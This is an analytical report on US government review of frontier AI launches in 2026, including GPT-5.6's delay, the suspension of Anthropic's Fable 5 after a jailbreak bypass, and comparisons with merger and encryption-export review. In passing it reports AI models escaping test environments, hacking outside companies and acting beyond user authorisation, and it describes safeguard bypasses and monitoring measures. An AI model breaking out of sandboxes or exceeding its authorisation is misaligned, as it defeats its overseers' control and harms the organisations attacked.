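*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the model, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. Altman also dealt with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during these discussions but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Repairs to the safeguards would suggest that officials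 found real problems, but the changes could have been only to the launch plan.

Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which its source had confirmed on Tuesday 7 July. OpenAI announced the launch late that night, and general release followed on Thursday 9 July. About 11 of the 13 days therefore passed before the clearance, and OpenAI took the other two to launch.

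Testing may not have filled even those 11 days. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as saying in late June that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the recent dispute over frontier models. CAISI tested both OpenAI's model and Anthropic's safeguards at around this time, so the order can't have stopped all its work. But if Ball is even partly right, OpenAI may have spent some of the 11 days waiting for testers to be available.

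### Whether the delay was really 13 days

Altman's statement is much better evidence than an ordinary announced launch date. He made it on the day itself, before he knew how long the wait would last, so he couldn't have chosen the date to make the eventual delay look longer. The product was also close to ready. On 26 June OpenAI published prices and a system card (a document describing the model's tests and safeguards) and began serving the models to customers, so it is very unlikely that the company was using the government as cover for unfinished engineering.

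OpenAI's own testing plans are the strongest reason to doubt that the government's request delayed the launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that people would carry out two more weeks of tests before launch. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, a day after the model was released. If OpenAI would have insisted on finishing those tests before opening access, the request did not delay the launch.

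That reading is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned open access for 26 June. OpenAI wrote in its post that human red-teaming "will continue in the preview period", which suggests that it used the preview for testing it would otherwise have done after launch, or not at all. This explanation is more likely than a mistaken launch plan, though only OpenAI's internal schedule could show which is correct.

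OpenAI's post also leaves unclear who wanted a staged release. It first attributes the limited preview to the government's request, but later says the company was adding stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of the model's "broader step change in capabilities" and uncertainty about how people might misuse it. OpenAI may have written the second explanation after agreeing to the request, to present the arrangement as prudent. But it may also have intended some limits of its own, in which case a fully open launch on 26 June was less certain than Altman made it sound.

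Altman's statement also covers only the last stage. If earlier discussions with officials had already pushed the planned launch to 26 June, the delay was longer than 13 days, but nobody has reported that they did. Based on the public record, 13 days is a sound estimate of the delay to general release, and only evidence from inside OpenAI would change that estimate much.

The delay affected only ordinary customers and came from the preview rather than from a review window before it. The first partners received the model on the day OpenAI had planned to launch, so the added-delay formula, which measures the wait until the first outside release, gives zero.

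### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: launched, then withdrawn

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The US government had already helped red-team Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together with UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, it spent thousands of hours testing them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

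At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under the government's export-control powers. It required the company to immediately suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

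The order thus affected American customers even though it was not aimed at them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls might have kept serving its American users under an order like this one, but it would still have lost the foreign engineers who maintain the model.

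### The reason for the order

The directive cited national security authorities but did not specify the concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

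Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure. It tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other products. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its analysis, so outsiders can't check whether officials had seen something worse.

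The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass, but warns that this rests on anonymous sources. If the report is accurate, the concern would make the government's reaction easier to understand.

The administration may have tried a request first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The requests presumably came before the order, since the model was no longer available afterwards. This is the closest thing to a public example of a company refusing the government and suffering for it. It is weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that declined a 30-day review, because officials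 were asking Anthropic to withdraw a product already on sale and had a specific security report.

### What changed before access resumed

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return first. On Friday 26 June, a few hours after OpenAI's preview began, Anthropic announced that it could restore the model to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter came with a list of more than 100 companies and government agencies, and Anthropic's employees also regained access. So the more capable and less protected model returned before the one with strong safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it.

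Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer; Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing the return of Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners.

Press estimates of the episode's length range from two weeks to "roughly three", so it helps to list its dates beside OpenAI's.

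| Release | Access withheld or withdrawn | Access opened | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, first US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own products | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6, general release | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so the product was slightly less convenient when customers got it back. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

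According to The Next Web, Lutnick said Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and address them on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models, and alert officials to malicious activity. Anthropic itself committed to giving officials expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning staff to work with the evaluators. It isn't clear from these accounts how much of the outage was spent training and testing the classifier and how much was spent negotiating terms. If the classifier was ready in a week, negotiation took up most of the outage.

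### Two different kinds of lost time

GPT-5.6's public release was delayed by days. Fable 5 launched on schedule but was then unavailable to customers for 19 days. Averaging GPT-5.6's delay with Fable 5's 19 days to find a "typical delay from review" would mix a late launch with an interruption in service.

The interruption is arguably worse for a business customer than a delayed launch. A company waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, but a company that moved its work to Fable 5 on 10 June had to move it back that weekend. Anthropic called the order a recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new launches.

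The two cases also affected each other's commercial results. An open launch on 26 June would have put GPT-5.6 on the market five days before Fable 5 returned. Instead, it launched eight days after Fable 5's return. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) noted updated models from Meta and SpaceXAI that same week, and some testers were already comparing GPT-5.6 unfavourably with Fable 5. Government action therefore first took OpenAI's main competitor off the market, then kept OpenAI from benefiting much from its absence.

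### Would a settled window have prevented this?

OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed the lack of a proper process more than the testing itself. OpenAI accepted the preview while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman said that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next launch to be much smoother. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, and it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute sets out how that power works.

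This explanation is convincing for GPT-5.6. Two days before launch, Lutnick was worried that some relevant agencies might not have tested the model, and a review window with a known opening date would have given those agencies a deadline. If the tests and discussions needed 11 days, officials could have started on 15 June and finished in time for an open launch on 26 June. But OpenAI could not have used the order's full 30 days, because a window ending on 26 June would have had to open on 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order.

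A review window would have helped much less with Fable 5. The government had already helped test the safeguards for weeks, yet it still learned of a bypass within three days of launch. More time might have turned up Amazon's technique, but Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so officials would eventually have faced a similar report. They lacked an agreed way to decide how serious such a report is.

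Anthropic has proposed a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added capability. The scale wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, but it would have given both sides a more precise question to argue about on 12 June than whether a jailbreak existed.

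Critics who regard the scheme as disguised licensing see the two cases as typical of how it works. Ball thought officials would keep refusing releases by default until they had rules, according to thezvi's summary of his essay. Neil Chilson predicted in a think-tank blog, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety calls the Anthropic order the first of its kind and expects such interventions to become more frequent as models grow more powerful.

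The critics are right that the August framework leaves in place the main tools the government used in June. Commerce still has its export-control powers, and nothing in the executive order stops an official from asking for a preview after a 30-day window has closed. But Ball was too pessimistic in predicting refusal by default, at least for these models, since both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release by 9 July. Thezvi, who largely shared Ball's criticisms, had expected the White House to allow the releases after some delay because holding them back would be too painful.

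If the missing procedure caused the trouble in June, late requests should become rare under the finished framework once companies submit models early. If the cause was officials' willingness to step in whenever a model alarmed them, developers should still expect more calls like Lutnick's, including after a review that seemed to go well.

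## Launches since August 2026 and the delays companies chose themselves

On 2 September 2026, a day before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the model. It appears to be the first review a developer has confirmed since the White House finished its framework in August. Google has since said it was giving officials early access to one of its models. Developers have launched several other models without making clear whether the government tested them first. In the same months, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic held models back for their own safety reasons, in some cases for longer than the government held back any model in June.

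### Major launches from July to December

The table covers the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to early December. "Unconfirmed" means there is no known public statement on whether officials tested the model before release, so it may have had a full 30-day review or none.

| Model | Announced | Limited access | General release | Government review and its length | Reason given for any delay |
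|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26 June | 9 July | Confirmed; about 11 days from preview to clearance | Government request |
| Claude Opus 5 | By 24 July | Not disclosed | By 24 July | Unconfirmed | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Not disclosed | 1 September | Unconfirmed | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | 3 September | Days later; exact date not disclosed | Confirmed; length not disclosed | Security, monitoring and control |
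| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not disclosed | 22 September | Unconfirmed | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 30 September | No date given at announcement | Early access confirmed; length not disclosed | Risk of misuse by hackers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 17 November | Not disclosed | By 17 November | Unconfirmed | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Mythos 5.2, by application | 9 November | Unconfirmed | None |
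| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | Not disclosed | 17 November | Unconfirmed | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Not disclosed | 18 November | Unconfirmed | None |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Anthropic dated its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The date for Opus 5.5 comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post. The ARC Prize Foundation published a score for Opus 5 on 24 July, and 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The date for Neon comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that republishes other people's commentary. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) shows only that Carbon was on sale before GPT-6.2 arrived.

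### How GPT-6 Astra reached customers

OpenAI slowed work on Astra before anyone outside the company could have. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, those models were not connected with Astra, but OpenAI temporarily slowed part of the development of its most advanced models in response. Among other steps, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts at tasks scored) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Axios reported that OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August.

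On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber risk. According to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a whole attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development while it dealt with this possibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the measures in place by launch, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and an alignment test that the model must pass before staff can use it.

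The launch itself took three days. On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and would be available "soon". On Wednesday, during a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, Altman told Axios about the government review. OpenAI began the release on Thursday.

In an Axios interview relayed by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman called the review productive and stressed that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it". He did not say when officials received the model, which agencies tested it or what they found. OpenAI's safety overview describes internal and external testing but does not mention the US government. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin,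 2026) reports that OpenAI's president also cited the US review, and adds that Europe has no check before release.

Altman's description of Astra's review as "productive" gives little indication of how long it took. He had used the same word in July about the review of GPT-5.6, which delayed general release by 13 days. During that review, officials reported problems, and OpenAI fixed some and defended others as intended behaviour, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*.

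The review lasted at most 29 days if it began after White House staff first went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August, because Altman spoke of it in the past tense on 2 September. It could have lasted longer if OpenAI gave officials the model earlier under its separate agreement with CAISI.

### Whether the review delayed Astra

The government review probably didn't delay the launch by much. OpenAI blamed the delay on security work, and nobody has publicly blamed the review. While OpenAI was strengthening its protections, officials had several weeks to test the model without holding up the launch. OpenAI had also said in June that it disliked the arrangement, so it would have had little reason to keep quiet if the review had caused a second delay.

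The timing leaves some room for doubt, though, because it is certain only that the review had ended by the day before launch. OpenAI took two days to release GPT-5.6 after officials cleared it, so the sequence would have looked much the same if the review had finished on 1 September and been the last thing OpenAI was waiting for. Ruling this out would require both the date officials finished and the date OpenAI's own safeguards were ready, and neither is public.

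OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to the plan Standart describes, a limited number of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and customers of OpenAI's programming interface, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock followed within days. The public version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing working demonstrations of an attack. OpenAI said it would gradually give vetted security specialists a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak.

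The staged period was therefore much shorter than the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in preview, even though Astra was the more dangerous model. This fits the view that the lack of a settled procedure caused the trouble in June. But OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards, which could have eased the launch even if the review procedure had not improved. Al Bayan reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model.

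### Argon and the launches without a confirmed review

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, in Arab News) reports that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would gather feedback from testers before a wider release. Google said it was staging the release to keep the model's abilities from hackers. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, with no date given.

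AFP's wording suggests that officials still had access when the first partners received the model, although under the executive order the government's period ends before that point. Either officials kept their access after their period ended, or Google let the government and the partners test at the same time. If they tested at the same time, the review added no delay for customers beyond the preview, which Google wanted anyway.

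The evidence for the other launches is only indirect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names UK AISI and two private organisations, Frontier Design and METR, as pre-release testers of Anthropic's November model, but names no American agency. This omission is only weak evidence that no American review took place, because Anthropic had promised in July to give officials expanded early access to models that push the frontier, and the company is unlikely to have dropped that promise within four months.

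Both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, reached the Critical level for cyber capability, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Yet OpenAI opened them to paying ChatGPT users and developers on the same day, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI had wanted this kind of open launch for GPT-5.6 but did not get it. If officials had the models for a full 30 days, they must have received them by 18 October, 20 days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Either OpenAI had the successor well advanced by then, it handed over an early version, or the review was shorter than 30 days.

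According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Four 30-day review windows could fit into that period only if they overlapped. Officials may instead have treated the family as one model, or decided that some versions fell below the classified threshold.

So many launches may have gone ahead without a visible wait because review runs alongside the companies' own testing without delaying anything, as its supporters hoped, or because it covers fewer launches than the order's wording suggests. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted in August that many details of the process were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

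### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope and authorisation its users set (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also presents it as the company's choice.

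OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so its delay has no end date, but customers got a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If so, users waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a new Astra, though they got a different and presumably better model. OpenAI seems to have released GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation, since Mynavi News compares its prices with those of the new Sol.

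In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta has not said how long the delay lasted. On 5 August, according to KTVU, Muse had hacked into another company's systems after a mistake in the test set-up gave it access to the internet. It isn't clear whether that incident caused the delay.

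### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei published an essay announcing several delays, and much of the press conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's words in full, and they are about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Pretraining comes months before a launch. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) correctly says that the change did not affect the models already on sale.

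Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

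The essay announced a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Neither delay has a stated length. Fable 5.2 went on general release on 9 November, so the release pause either didn't cover every model or didn't begin before mid-November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two main delays and notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months.

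The release pause matters more for launch planning than the six-week delay to pretraining. Faster work in later stages can make up some of the pretraining delay, but a pause that lasts until a classifier is good enough delays the launch by however long the classifier takes.

Tech Trenches is sceptical about the six-week delay because Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the day pretraining will begin. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so the November announcement looks less like news. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, though the delay could also be convenient for Anthropic's reputation.

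### How the chosen delays compare with the government's

The delays below held up different things, so the middle column is as important as the length.

| Who decided | What was held up | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, by request | General release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
| Commerce Department, by order | Service of Fable 5, after launch | 19 days |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | 14 days |
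| OpenAI | A new Astra, from the October plan to GPT-6.2 | 17 to 47 days |
| Anthropic | Mythos, February to June | About four months |
| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of some new models | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Muse | Not disclosed |

The longest delay was for Mythos, and Anthropic chose it. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was roughly nine times as long as OpenAI's wait for what was in effect permission to release GPT-5.6. In his November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

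Among release delays of known length, those the companies chose have kept customers waiting longer than those the government caused. The comparison is imperfect because a company's own delay is partly a response to what it expects from others, including officials. After the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market over a single bypass of its safeguards, any developer whose model acted outside its instructions had reason to fear something similar. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason, although it has not said so and the safety concerns alone were enough to justify the decision.

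Companies also gain more from announcing a delay they chose than from admitting to one they were pushed into. A developer that spent three weeks fixing a flaw found by officials could truthfully describe the time as safety work. Several rows in the table rely on the companies' own accounts of whether a delay was chosen or imposed, so the government's share of the delays may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

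### Time between flagship launches

If review slowed releases noticeably, the gaps between each developer's top models should be longer. The second half of 2025 is a reasonable baseline because it covers the same time of year and came well before Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026.

| Developer | Second half of 2025 | Since 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, 97 days; GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, 29 days | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, 56 days; GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days |
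| Anthropic, Opus models | Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, 111 days | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, 60 days |
| Anthropic, Fable models | None yet | Fable 5 to 5.1, 84 days; 5.1 to 5.2, 69 days |
| Google | One flagship, Gemini 3 Pro | Argon, then four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks |

OpenAI's average gap was 63 days in the earlier period and about 66 in the later one, a difference too small to be meaningful. Anthropic shortened the gap between Opus models by almost half. Google's launches sped up the most, which critics of review would not have predicted. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Argon arrived after a long gap at the top of the company's range, and the other Gemini 4 models then followed within weeks, all under the finished framework.

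A comparison with the months just before the order is less precise. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, 40 to 69 days later depending on the April date. The next two upgrades took 84 and 69 days. These intervals are weak evidence of a slowdown, because the 84 days include 19 when Fable 5 was unavailable, as well as the launch of Opus 5 in July. Across the industry, Neil Chilson counted six new models in a three-month period before the order. From September to November, OpenAI and Anthropic together made five launches, and Google's bring the total to at least nine.

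These figures make a large slowdown unlikely. They can't exclude a small one, such as a week or two on some launches, because the gaps vary by much more than that for other reasons.

### Government testing before there was a window

OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI in 2025, so for them the comparison of launch gaps can show only the effect of what the order added.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. Only some of them involved unreleased models, so fewer could have delayed a launch. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published how many days it had with each model in 2024 and 2025, so it is impossible to say whether 30 days is more or less than they used to get.

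According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a machine-written summary of an OpenAI post, the teams repeatedly probed a system, strengthened its safeguards and tested it again. The work led to fixes in products that were already in wide use. Testing of that kind can continue after launch, so it need not delay one. The good record of the early years is therefore only limited reassurance about a review that is supposed to end before the first customer gets the model.

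### Why the launches can't isolate the effect of review

Every large American developer had or disclosed a serious safety incident within about two months before or after the framework's completion. KTVU lists OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, Meta's Muse incident on 5 August, and Google's report on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. A developer whose launch slipped during this period might have been waiting for officials, rebuilding its test environments, or both.

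The framework also reached all the leading companies in the same week, so no similar group went without it. Developers of open models, which the framework reportedly excludes, are the closest comparison group. But they differ in capabilities, finances and often country, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their launch dates and those of closed models.

Even a perfect comparison group would not help much with so few launches. OpenAI made three flagship releases in the 131 days from 9 July to 17 November, an average of about 66 days apart. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, there would have been three gaps instead of two, and the average would have been 44 days. OpenAI's decision not to release it then, based on its own tests, lengthened the average by 22 days. The only delay to a general release that anyone has traced to the government was 13 days.

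## What fixed review periods have done in other industries

The United States has used fixed review periods for encryption exports, large mergers and new medicines for decades, so they have a much longer record than the AI window. Encryption exporters and merging companies can generally go ahead when the period ends, unless the government acts. A drug company must wait for approval even if the reviewers miss their deadline.

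### Encryption exports: a wait that starts with the paperwork

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products that contain encryption. For certain products, the exporter must submit a classification request, which describes the product in technical detail so that officials can decide which export rules apply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the exporter may sell the product more widely 30 days after submitting the request.

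The products concerned are the more sensitive ones. The list in BIS's *License Exception ENC* includes network infrastructure, encryption source code, code-breaking software and network penetration tools. Penetration tools, which people use to break into computer systems, are probably the closest thing in the export rules to an AI model that is good at hacking.

The NSA also takes part in this system. According to BIS, an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews all classification requests and the reports that exporters file. The NSA, which decides which AI models the June order covers, therefore has long experience of reviewing commercial technology under a 30-day time limit.

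Once an exporter has filed its request, it can ship immediately to customers in a list of mostly allied countries, according to BIS guidance. The 30-day wait applies only to sales elsewhere, and countries under the strictest US embargoes remain off limits even after it ends.

Until 2010, exporters of most mass-market encryption products had to wait 30 days for a technical review. Under BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), they could instead register electronically, export at once and send in an annual report. The 30-day wait remained for only a few categories.

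An exporter can avoid any delay by filing during development. The rules let a company develop new products internally without a classification request, and the waiting period starts when the company files, even if the product is unfinished. If a company settles its encryption design on 1 March, files that day and starts selling on 1 May, the wait does not delay the launch.

It is harder to establish whether exporters really file that early, because there don't appear to be public figures comparing filing dates with first sales. The 2010 change suggests that the wait was delaying some exporters, since immediate authorisation would have been of little use if they had all filed a month ahead. But the change also reduced their paperwork, so this is weak evidence.

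An AI developer can copy the exporters' method only in part. A company can answer the technical questionnaire in a classification request once the encryption design is settled, even if the rest of the product is unfinished. Officials reviewing an AI model, however, reportedly want a near-final version. It therefore helps launch planners to ask early which parts of the review can start from documents, because only the parts that need the near-final model have to wait for it.

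### Mergers: 30 days for most deals and most of a year for a few

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The wait is 15 days for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares.

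The agencies can shorten the wait by granting early termination or extend it with a Second Request, a demand for more documents and data. After a Second Request, the companies can't complete the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, so how long the extension lasts depends partly on how fast they gather the material.

The FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives the number of times each event occurred. The second column below counts only deals in which the agencies could have issued a Second Request.

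| Fiscal year | Deals | Second Requests | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,030 | 61 (3.0%) | 1,107 of 1,507 requested |
| 2021 | 3,413 | 66 (1.9%) | 417 of 2,124 requested |
| 2023 | 1,735 | 37 (2.1%) | None of 780 requested |
| 2025 | 1,944 | 41 (2.1%) | 265 of 911 requested |

The agencies granted about 79% of requests for early termination in the ten years to 2020, according to A&O Shearman's *HSR in transition*, but suspended the practice in February 2021. They resumed it in February 2025, but at a much slower pace than in Trump's first term (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). The 30-day limit did not change in those years, so a company that expected a short review in 2021 would have waited longer than planned solely because the policy changed. An AI developer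 could make the same mistake if it starts planning for two-week reviews because its first few government reviews ended early.

A Second Request delays a deal far more than the loss of early termination does. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), which the law firm Akin bases on public statements by agencies and companies, reports that these investigations lasted 9.1 months on average when they ended in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025. Akin seems to count from the signing or announcement of a deal, so its figures include some time before the companies filed. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), which covers only significant investigations, reports a similar average of 9.9 months and advises companies to allow about 10. The agencies let the deal go ahead in 14 of the 16 investigations that Akin counted for the first half of 2026.

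A Second Request delays an individual deal much longer than a routine review does, but these rare cases probably don't account for most of the total delay from merger review. At 9.1 months each, the 41 Second Requests of fiscal 2025 add up to about 370 months of waiting. Roughly 1,640 deals had neither a Second Request nor early termination, and at about a month each they add up to more than four times as much.

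Not all of this waiting adds delay. The FTC's *Getting in Sync with HSR Timing Considerations* (2017) notes that companies must often fit the filing around other regulators' requirements and the deal's own conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how long the ordinary wait holds up the average deal, but the extended cases would account for most of the added delay only if that figure were less than about a week.

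Companies sometimes agree to more time than the law requires. They can withdraw a notification and refile it, which restarts the initial period. The FTC says this gives staff more time to narrow or resolve their concerns, but warns that a Second Request may still follow. After a Second Request, the FTC has used a model agreement in which companies promise not to close the deal for 60 to 90 days after complying, although the statute requires only 30. It calls that range a benchmark, not an upper limit. Companies that restrict the staff's time may lose their chance to meet the commissioners before a decision.

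An AI developer may face the same kind of bargain if officials ask for more than 30 days, because a company that expects to deal with them again has reason to agree.

The agencies have also tried to shorten the long cases. In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a return to targeted Second Requests, which focus on the main issues. According to Dechert, under an optional fast track the department decides about five weeks after receiving the priority documents whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue with a full review.

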